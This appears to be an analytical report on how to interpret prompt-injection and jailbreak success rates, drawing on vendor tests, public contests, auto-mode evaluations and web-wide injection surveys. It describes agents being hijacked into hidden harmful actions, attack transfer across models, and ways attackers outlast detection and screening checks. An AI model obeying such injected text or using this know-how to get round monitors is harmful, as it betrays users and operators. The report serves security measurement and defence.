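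Judging adds uncertainty to the results. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the response as harmful. One judge classified 20% of the responses it received as harmful, while another classified 66.5% that way. With four votes required, the jailbreak rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. If one vote had been enough, the order would have reversed, with 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. The judges also received only responses that an earlier automated check had flagged, so they could remove false successes but not recover those the check had missed.

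Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, which may explain part of its worse result. The comparison is a reason not to assume that each release is more robust than the last, but it isn't a precise measure of the decline. The study also warns that a model handling millions of conversations a day would produce a steady stream of harmful outputs, but it doesn't measure how many of those conversations are attacks.

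### A benchmark at 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results for several attempt counts and several kinds of task. The newest figures in this report are from September 2026 and cover Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released a successor, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

One of Anthropic's tests is a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer's graphical interface. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. For comparison, the table includes the 15-attempt figure calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming identical, independent attempts. This figure is a range because the published single-attempt rates are rounded.

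| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |

For Opus 5 and Fable 5, the measured rates are a little below the formula's range, as we would expect if some scenarios were harder than others. The gap is wider for models that fail more often. In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The formula would give about 38% for 15 attempts.

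According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from Gray Swan got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on an older benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula for independent attempts gives 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for 100, far above the measured 63%.

For Fable 5.1, the single-attempt rate is too low to show any such pattern. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, which is reasonably compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs were independent. Most successful attacks were on computer-use tasks, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. A company whose agent operates a computer should therefore start from 4.1% rather than the overall figure of 1.0%, which would be misleading.

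The benchmark allows several attempts, but it is still a static test. An attacker with 15 attempts uses attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly against other models, and learns nothing between attempts. The score also depends on the collection of attacks. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, on an earlier version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and 4.8% in September. By September its test setup also passed some requests to an older model, but this made little difference on the benchmark for the Fable models, so the newer attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the increase.

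Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because many of the attacks were tailored to those models and would make them look worse than the rest. This is fair for comparing models, but it makes the results less useful to an operator, because real attackers can tailor attacks to whichever model the operator uses, and the remaining models were not tested that way.

### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

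For coding and computer use, Anthropic also runs an attacking program from Gray Swan called Shade, which makes 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column of the table gives the number of scenarios in which we would expect at least one success if every attempt in the test were independent and had the same chance of success. All the results are for models that think before answering. Some of the tests used prompt injection probes, detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

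| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, September | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes, coding, September | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5, coding, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes, coding, September | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Opus 5, coding, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
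| Mythos 5, coding, July | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Mythos 5 with probes, coding, July | 0.41% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Mythos 5, computer use, July | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 11 |
| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

In every row, the attacker succeeded in fewer scenarios than expected if success were equally likely in each, often less than half as many. Some scenarios were probably easier than others, and an attacker that had found a working approach may also have kept using it. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show when each success happened or how similar the successful attacks were.

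Between July and September, the per-attempt attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The model was the same, but the system around it had changed. Of the September requests that got a valid response, the misuse filter had handed 57% to Opus 4.8, which resists prompt injection less well. The filter thus increased exposure to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. An operator who had estimated breach risk from the July figures would have needed a new estimate, even without changing models.

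Earlier results had the same uneven pattern at much higher rates. According to the security vendor SuperAlign, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that attackers succeeded in computer use 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In coding, no attack succeeded, even within 200 attempts. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI and Google had published no comparable figures for repeated attempts on their models.

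If the February test also used 14 scenarios, 78.6% is 11 of them. In July the attacker broke seven of 14 on Opus 4.8 and one of 14 on Opus 5, so defences against this type of attacker have improved. The improvement may not hold against stronger attackers, such as the later version of Shade that succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5.

### What concentrated failures mean for an operator

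Opus 5's July result in computer use is the clearest case. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate on that scenario was 7.5% (15 of 200 attempts), while all 2,600 attempts on the other 13 failed.

The average of 0.54% doesn't describe either group. For a company that faces 300 attempts a month from an attacker of this ability, the average implies about 1.6 breaches a month. If the company's agent does the kind of work in the vulnerable scenario, the expected number is about 22, and the attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once within nine attempts. If the agent's work resembles the other 13 scenarios, the test recorded no breaches. By the rule of three, this attacker's average success rate across those 13 scenarios is at most about 0.12%. For any one of them, with 200 attempts, the limit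 is 1.5%.

The company therefore needs to know which scenario failed. If it involved an agent that can both read private files and fill in web forms, for example, the company could withdraw one of those permissions and prevent every breach of the kind the test found. Reducing the average rate from 0.54% to 0.3% might help the company much less. Anthropic's tables give the number of broken scenarios but don't identify them. Developers have a good reason not to publish working attacks, but they could describe the type of task and the permissions involved without helping an attacker much.

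Concentrated failures are also easier to fix than scattered ones, as the July browser tests illustrate. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often on Opus 5 (3.70% of attempts) as on Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93%), but they broke a similar number of environments, 11 on Opus 5 and nine on Sonnet 5. About 48 attacks succeeded in the 11 Opus 5 environments, an average of more than four each. Only about 12 succeeded in the nine Sonnet 5 environments, so at least six of those had a single success in ten attempts.

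Sonnet 5 is the better choice for an operator who is harmed by every breach. An operator who mainly cares how many kinds of harm an attacker can achieve would find the models about equal after ten attempts. Sonnet 5's count of these harms would probably have kept rising with more attempts, because its failures were rare and spread out. Ten attempts are enough to cause a breach in an environment where nearly half of attacks succeed, but usually not in one where only 1% do.

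With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments on either model. If these environments are a random sample of those that matter, up to 2.3% of those that matter could still be vulnerable within ten attempts. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were static. Testers had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adjusted them to get past auto mode.

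Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic writes that the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". Checking different things may well reduce the number of attacks that both layers miss, as it did for the rules and AI judges in Yang's study, but only a count of those attacks could support a claim of independence.

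### When the two measures disagree

For Mythos 5 in the coding test, adding probes reduced the attempt-level rate from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That is about 36 successes over 8 scenarios without probes, and about 33 over 11 with them. A vendor could cite the same table to describe the probes as a small improvement or as a clear step backwards.

Neither description would be justified. The probes only inspect what the tools return, so they seem unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack. Chance is a better explanation. If each attempt at a scenario has a one in 200 chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, and two identical tests would give different results for that scenario 46% of the time. With several such scenarios among the 40, a change of three is unremarkable. Even if all eight original scenarios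 broke again, so that the three changes were all new breaks, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four if the probes made no difference.

A correction from Anthropic helps show how much these counts vary. In September it disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs in earlier system cards. Claude 5 models could think in runs marked "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. The two July rows for Opus 5 in coding therefore describe nearly the same system, yet one has about 45 successes over 13 scenarios and the other about 33 over eight. The number of broken scenarios can thus differ by five with almost no change to the system.

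The variation may be larger in computer use. In July, 2.25% of attempts on Sonnet 5 with thinking succeeded, in four of 14 scenarios. In the runs marked "without thinking", 6.04% succeeded, in seven scenarios. If the mislabelling affected these runs too, two similar setups gave about 63 and 169 successes. Totals from independent attempts with the same fixed success rate would almost never differ by so much. Clustered successes could produce such a gap, since an attacker who finds a working approach early in a scenario might then succeed dozens of times there.

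Probes cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4 in the July coding test, and from 27 to 11 in September. Even if the four scenarios broken with probes in July had all held without them, a change this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 20. If the four were among the original 13, which is more likely, it would occur about one time in 250. The probes clearly helped Opus 5 against this attacker, and the Mythos 5 result is weak evidence that they did nothing for that model.

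Anthropic discusses noise in one case, the Opus 5 computer-use runs marked "without thinking". The attempt-level success rate in those runs rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when probes were added. This was one additional success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly says that it can't be told apart from noise. The test is less precise than 2,800 attempts would suggest, because they covered only 14 scenarios and all the successes were in one of them. If the 14 are treated as a random sample of possible computer-use tasks, the share of tasks that this attacker could break within 200 attempts might be anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%. Only more scenarios would narrow that range much.

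### How realistic the test attacker is

Anthropic describes the threat model in its coding and computer-use tests as "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually know less about their targets and risk being detected each time they retry.

This argument is reasonable for an office assistant with an unusual set of tools and a watchful security team. It is weaker for a popular product that many companies use in its standard form, because an attacker can open an account, set up a similar agent and practise on it. The provider might notice the practice, but the victim's logs would contain only the final version of the attack, in one email or web page. A test that allows 200 attempts is therefore more realistic for this kind of attacker than it may seem.

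The coding test is also lenient in that Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newest ones. Its attacks may therefore exploit weaknesses that Anthropic has since fixed, and miss new weaknesses. Anthropic says the attacker in the July computer-use test was optimised directly against the test cases, which makes that test stricter.

These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes. Training on the test scenarios makes the rate too high for most real attackers, while training on older models makes it too low for one who studies the current model. An operator therefore can't treat 2.68%, or even 90.93%, as an upper or lower limit on the success rate in its own office. Gray Swan could measure the first bias by training the attacker on half of the 40 coding scenarios and reporting the results on the other half. It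 could measure the second by training one copy of the attacker on older models and another on the current one.

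## Competitions, public challenges and live systems

Nearly all the attacks discussed so far came from a few programs and research teams. Public contests draw hundreds or thousands of people, some of whom find attacks that no laboratory has tried. But an operator can't tell from the results how closely the contestants resemble real attackers, or how many of their attempts were serious. A count of 6,000 emails, for example, includes jokes as well as careful attacks. Live systems face real attackers, but the companies that run them publish little about how often the systems are attacked or how many attacks they stop.

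### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026 Gray Swan, which also supplies Anthropic's test attacker, published the results of a three-week contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), including at least once against every model.

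Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. Contestants could see the conversation up to that point and the agent's response to each attempt, so they could learn from failures. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

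The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, contestants broke 13 of 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If those successes had been spread across the scenarios at random, they would have broken about 30, so they were concentrated in certain scenarios, as they were in Anthropic's own tests. Contestants chose which scenarios to attack, so some of this concentration may reflect where they spent their effort.

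The published rates count only harmful actions that left no sign in the agent's reply, so they are too low for an operator who suffers the harm either way. If an agent forwards confidential mail and then mentions it, the user learns of the breach but can't undo it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts led to the harmful action, and roughly half of those left no sign in the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. On Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions left no sign, so the agent took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

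The 50 most active contestants made about 88% of the attempts, averaging nearly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. One person's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues link sudden rises in successes on two models to the discovery of templates that worked widely. The results therefore depend heavily on who happened to enter, and the 272,000 attempts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be.

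Apart from such jumps, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the assumption that expected breaches grow in proportion to the number of attempts. However, the researchers removed exact duplicates but still counted reworded attacks on scenarios that had already been broken, so the steady rate doesn't mean that contestants would eventually have broken every scenario on every model.

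Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. They also asked developers to switch off any additional filters, so a deployed product may do better. But an attacker who already has a working attack can succeed more often than these rates suggest, because the rates include every draft contestants tried before succeeding. When the researchers reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. For Opus 4.5, a success rate of one half is about 100 times the published rate of 0.5%.

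### Attacks that work on more than one model

If companies use different models, the risk of simultaneous breaches falls only if attacks that succeed on one model tend to fail on the others. To measure this, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others.

| Model on which the attacks had worked | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
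|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was uncommon. Companies using a mixture of models would therefore have had little protection from an attacker who had broken Opus 4.5, but much more from one who had practised only on Qwen. Opus 4.5 resisted recycled attacks especially well. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 worked on it, and at least a third of those had already beaten it in the contest.

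Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 came from at most 13 scenarios, which may be the easiest ones on every model. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, which would make transfer look more common. The researchers could test their explanation by comparing attacks that beat strong models with attacks that beat weak ones in the same scenarios. Until they do, the 44–81% range is best read as a warning that an attack that beats a leading model may also work elsewhere.

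Attacks can also work on models newer than the ones they were written for. In an earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, people attacked an email assistant running on two models from 2024. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) later replayed those attacks on newer models without adapting them. The attacks made GPT-5 send an unauthorised email 22.8% of the time, although attacks from older benchmarks had succeeded on that model at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then had a language model write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, without letting it learn from failed attempts. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on the larger GPT-5.2.

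### Attempts, teams and sessions

LLMail-Inject ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 participants and 461,640 attempts. Participants had to get an email past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message. In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (0.8%) succeeded. That rate gives little idea of how likely a determined team was to succeed, so the researchers also counted the teams that beat each defence and how many attempts they needed.

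| Defence | Attacks caught in a later replay | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44% | 159 |
| Screening by a language model | 99.4% | 32% | 506 |
| Combined defences | 99.8% | 17% | not reported |

The detection rates cover first-phase attacks that could fool the assistant when no detector stopped them. The share of teams refers to the task of stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the emails. The combined defences also marked outside text as data, but the replay left out that step.

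The screening model caught 99.4% of the attacks in the replay, yet 32% of the teams that tried to get past it eventually did. The figures differ because participants had written many of the replayed attacks with other defences in mind, while a team facing the screening model knew about it and could make hundreds of attempts. The 32% is closer to the risk a company should expect from a persistent attacker as skilled as these teams, though a vendor could accurately advertise the 99.4%.

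The average number of attempts leaves out teams that gave up, so it understates how hard the defences were for a typical team. It also hides wide variation. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier it was 426, nearly five times the average of 89. A few teams probably needed many hundreds of attempts, while most successful teams needed far fewer than 89. Treating the average as a success rate of 1 in 89 would therefore make a successful team's early attempts look less likely to work than they were.

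The contest may be an exception to the tendency of safeguards to miss the same attacks. About half of the first-phase emails escaped detection, and about 24,000, flagged or not, made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted. If these outcomes were independent, about 12,000 emails would have done both, but only 3,000 did. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which disguising an attack makes it less effective. However, the totals combine different tasks, models and defences, and probably include harmless test emails that no detector should flag. They therefore don't show that the trade-off will protect a particular system. Testing that would require measuring how often attacks on that system both escape detection and succeed.

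In the second phase, the researchers strengthened several defences at once. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers cannot tell which change was responsible.

In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Success can also be counted by session, which covers one player's attempts at one level. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from 36,286 sessions in late 2024. In one version, GPT-4 guarded the password and a second GPT-4 call checked its answers. Players got the password in 61% of sessions, and successful sessions took 14 attempts on average.

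Comparisons between levels show that the results depend on who attacks. One level used a long list of security instructions, and the final level combined these with further checks. Players failed less often at the final level than at the one with only the instructions in six of the nine combinations of model and task, although the added checks should have made it harder. This is probably because only players who had beaten all the earlier defences could reach the final level. A company that attracts skilled attackers could likewise have a higher breach rate than a less well-defended company that attracts only beginners.

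### Six thousand emails and no leak

In the email challenge described at the start, nobody got the assistant to reveal its secret. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, the organiser, Irarrázaval (2026), reports that over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and a few lines of instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email.

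The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate per email at 0.05%. But emails from one person tend to resemble one another, and one participant sent 20 variations in four minutes, so counting people is safer than counting emails. That gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the share of similar people who would succeed by sending a few emails each.

Both limits apply only to people like those who took part, so neither covers a skilled attacker. Suppose one person in 5,000 knows an attack that would almost always work on this assistant. If the 2,000 participants were a random sample, there would be a 67% chance that none of them knew it. Someone who did know it might also save it for a more valuable target. If that person attacked a company, almost all of their attempts would succeed, even if many ordinary attempts had failed.

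The conditions also favoured the assistant. Replying to every email would have cost too much, so Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, and attackers usually learned nothing from a failure. He thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts. The assistant also came to suspect a security exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval changed the system to process each email separately. An office assistant that receives one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones would have no such warning. If the assistant was unusually wary for half of the 6,000 emails, only the other 3,000 tested its normal behaviour, and the upper limit on the success rate per email rises to 0.1%.

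The same model did much worse in Anthropic's February computer-use tests, where 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The tasks and attackers were different, so an operator shouldn't assume the 0.05% rate applies to another system.

Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, though he still wouldn't trust an agent with unlimited permissions. Willison agreed that developers' training of models against these attacks appears to work. But he said 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

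### A test with no successes and an attack that worked

A professional test can leave the same gap. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, on several plans. Auto mode uses automated checks instead of asking the user to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts worked on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a similar automatic review, 5.83% of attempts worked.

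If the 720 attempts on each model were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.42%. But ten runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. If each scenario is counted once instead, attacks could still succeed within ten attempts in as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

Auto mode's contribution is also unclear, because without it the attacks succeeded on Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

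Tests of auto mode's own checks found more failures. In one study, the checks let through 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The checks missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened the checks and 7% afterwards. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic rightly warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

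Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that attacks he had designed for Opus 5 in auto mode worked in 60–80% of runs, in samples of five, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger cautioned that these samples do not establish a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they rule out a rate as low as 0.42% for his attack, since three or more successes would then occur in less than one in a million samples of five. The two results are consistent because the commissioned test measured a fixed set of attacks developed on an older model, while Rehberger designed his for the system he was testing.

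Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation when Anthropic published its result, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop every attack that arrives through outside software. Rehberger recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. These limits would still apply if an attack got past both the model and the automated checks.

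### Attacks on the open web

To estimate breaches on a live system, an operator needs to know how often attacks arrive. This is easiest to measure on the public web, which researchers can search without access to private data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A small number of templates accounted for most of the injections. In 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rates among smaller models reading plain text.

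On these figures, an agent that reads 10,000 randomly chosen pages a month would encounter an injection about once every ten months. Even at the 8% rate, it would follow one about once a decade.

The true risk could be much lower or much higher than this estimate. Some of the instructions only try to keep AI crawlers away or detect automated visitors, so following them might not harm the user. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, and some agents never read those parts. However, trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) reports that the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases and variants and call their count a lower bound. The search could miss disguised or non-English instructions and pages behind a login. More importantly, someone attacking a particular company would put the text where that company's agent is likely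 to read it, so the average over random pages wouldn't apply.

Google similarly searched an archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. Many of the first matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so its researchers filtered them with a language model and then human reviewers. Most of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or requests that AI systems stay away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were unsophisticated. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the totals, so the absolute increase is unknown. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year, and an operator's estimate of attack volume would soon be out of date.

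Other reports show that attacks occur but do not give a rate. Microsoft observed many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. Forcepoint, a security company, published examples of injections on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

None of these companies reports the number of attacks per million emails or documents that an assistant reads, which is the figure the security manager needs most. They also don't report how many times a real attacker tries the same target, what share of attacks they detect, or how quickly they cut an attacker off. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can check whether a laboratory success rate predicts the number of real breaches.

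### Persistence and detection

For now, contests provide the only figures here on how many attempts each attacker makes, and they vary enormously.

| Contest | Average attempts per person | What attackers learned from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Email challenge | about 3 | usually nothing |
| Gandalf | about 18 | the chatbot's answer or a refusal |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | about 585 | the agent's response |
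| LLMail-Inject, first phase | about 600 | which steps of the attack had worked |

People persisted most in the two contests that combined detailed feedback with prize money, though the contests differed in many other ways. An attacker who gets no feedback from an office assistant may give up after a few emails, but one who can practise on a copy of the assistant could make hundreds of attempts before sending the company anything.

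An operator's own logs are probably the best source of data on local attack volume, if they record enough. Microsoft (2026) warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. Even good logs identify only the attacks that a person or tool recognised. Suppose a filter correctly flags 270 malicious emails in a month. If it catches 99.4% of attacks, as the screening model did in the LLMail-Inject replay, there were about 272 attacks and it missed two. But the contest's original text classifier caught only 42.5% of second-phase attacks. At that rate, the same 270 flags would imply about 635 attacks, 365 of them missed.

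False alarms distort the count in the other direction. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 harmless emails will produce 1,000 false alarms, which someone has to separate from the 270 real attacks.

Detection can also stop attackers before they succeed. Pfister and colleagues tested this on recorded Gandalf sessions in which the winning prompt had got past every defence. Ending a session after the combined defence had flagged three attempts would have stopped 75% of these attackers. That figure is probably optimistic, because a real attacker might get around the rule by opening another account or practising elsewhere.

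The rule would also lock out some honest users. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts and 26% of harmless prompts the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. If these errors were independent, someone who sent ten ordinary prompts would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of triggering three flags. The chance would be about 50% for someone whose ten prompts all resembled attacks, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on passwords.

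Claude Code has a less strict rule. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. In its coding study of 1,053 paid participants, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants rejected it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen at least 50 requests. Returning control to the user may therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker.

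In the email challenge, Google stopped the attacks by suspending the assistant's mail account for three days. At a real company, this would also have cut off legitimate email.

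## Estimating breaches for a particular deployment

To estimate next month's breaches, the security manager has to combine a success rate from a test with facts about the company's own attackers. Attackers arrive, and each pursues one or more goals. An attacker keeps trying to achieve a goal until an attempt works, the attacker gives up or someone intervenes. An attack that works may then work again until somebody fixes the weakness. The estimate multiplies these steps:

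expected breaches = A × G × S × R

expected harm = expected breaches × H

| Input | Meaning | Where the manager can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attackers in the period | Logs, plus a judgement about attacks nobody noticed |
| G | Goals per attacker | Logs and judgement |
| S | Chance that an attacker achieves a goal before giving up or meeting a block | Tests for the success rate, logs for the number of attempts |
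| R | Breaches per successful attack, including the first | Replay tests, and incident records for the time to fix |
| H | Average harm per breach | Judgement, based on what the assistant can reach |

If every attacker made exactly *k* attempts at each goal, S would be the ASR@*k* of a test attacker with similar skill. Testers can also estimate part of R by replaying attacks that have worked. Everything else has to come from the company's logs or from judgement, because published figures on attack volume are too sparse to use directly.

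Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the inputs are unrelated, and persistent attackers are often the skilled ones. Suppose nine casual attackers each make two attempts, with a 0.02% chance of success per attempt, while one skilled attacker makes 200 attempts with a 2% chance. The skilled attacker alone can expect four successes. But multiplying ten attackers by the group's average of 21.8 attempts and its average chance of 0.218% gives only about half a success. The manager should therefore estimate successes separately for each kind of attacker and add the results.

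### The race between success and detection

The number of attempts depends partly on how soon the defender notices. Suppose someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and each failure leads the provider to close the account with probability *d*. An attempt then leads to success with probability *p*, to a closed account with probability (1 − p)d, or to another attempt with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of succeeding on the first attempt is *p*, on the second it is p × (1 − p)(1 − d), and each later term shrinks by the same factor. The sum of this series is the chance of eventual success:

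p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = p / [p + (1 − p)d].

With *p* at 0.2% and *d* at 5%, an account lasts about 19 attempts on average, and the attacker succeeds on 3.9% of accounts. When *p* is much smaller than *d*, this share is close to *p*/*d*, so doubling the chance of detection helps about as much as halving the success rate. Attempts end whether the attacker gives up or the account is closed, so *d* can cover both.

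An attacker with 50 independent accounts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the provider closed every account after its first failure, the chance would still be 9.5%, because closing an account after a failure cannot prevent a success on the first attempt. How hard it is to open a new account therefore matters as much as how quickly the provider closes old ones. Counting per account also fails when the provider cannot link an attacker's attempts to one another, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

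The 86% figure also depends on every account having the same chance of success. Suppose nine goals in ten are impossible and attempts at the others succeed 2% of the time, so the average is still 0.2%. If the attacker picks one goal at random and uses all 50 accounts on it, the chance of success is only 10%, because that goal is probably impossible.

The value of *p* also usually changes from one attempt to the next. About half of the successes in the adaptive searches against the two Fable models came at the first step, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the yield had fallen sharply by the third. Closing accounts after a dozen failures would have prevented few of those successes.

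A tester can deal with a changing *p* by publishing the whole curve. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. For each harmful goal, it records which of a series of strategies was the first to work. The result is a survival curve, Sur(s), the share of goals still unachieved after *s* strategies. An operator can combine such a curve with a local estimate of *d*. The share of goals that fall at attempt *i* is Sur(i − 1) − Sur(i), and the attacker gets that far with probability (1 − d)^(i−1), so the chance of eventual success is the sum of

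[Sur(i − 1) − Sur(i)] × (1 − d)^(i−1)

over all attempts. Suppose 2% of goals fall at the first attempt and another 2% at the fiftieth. A test with 50 attempts would report 4%. With *d* at 5%, only 8% of attackers would get as far as the fiftieth attempt, and the operator's figure would be about 2.2%.

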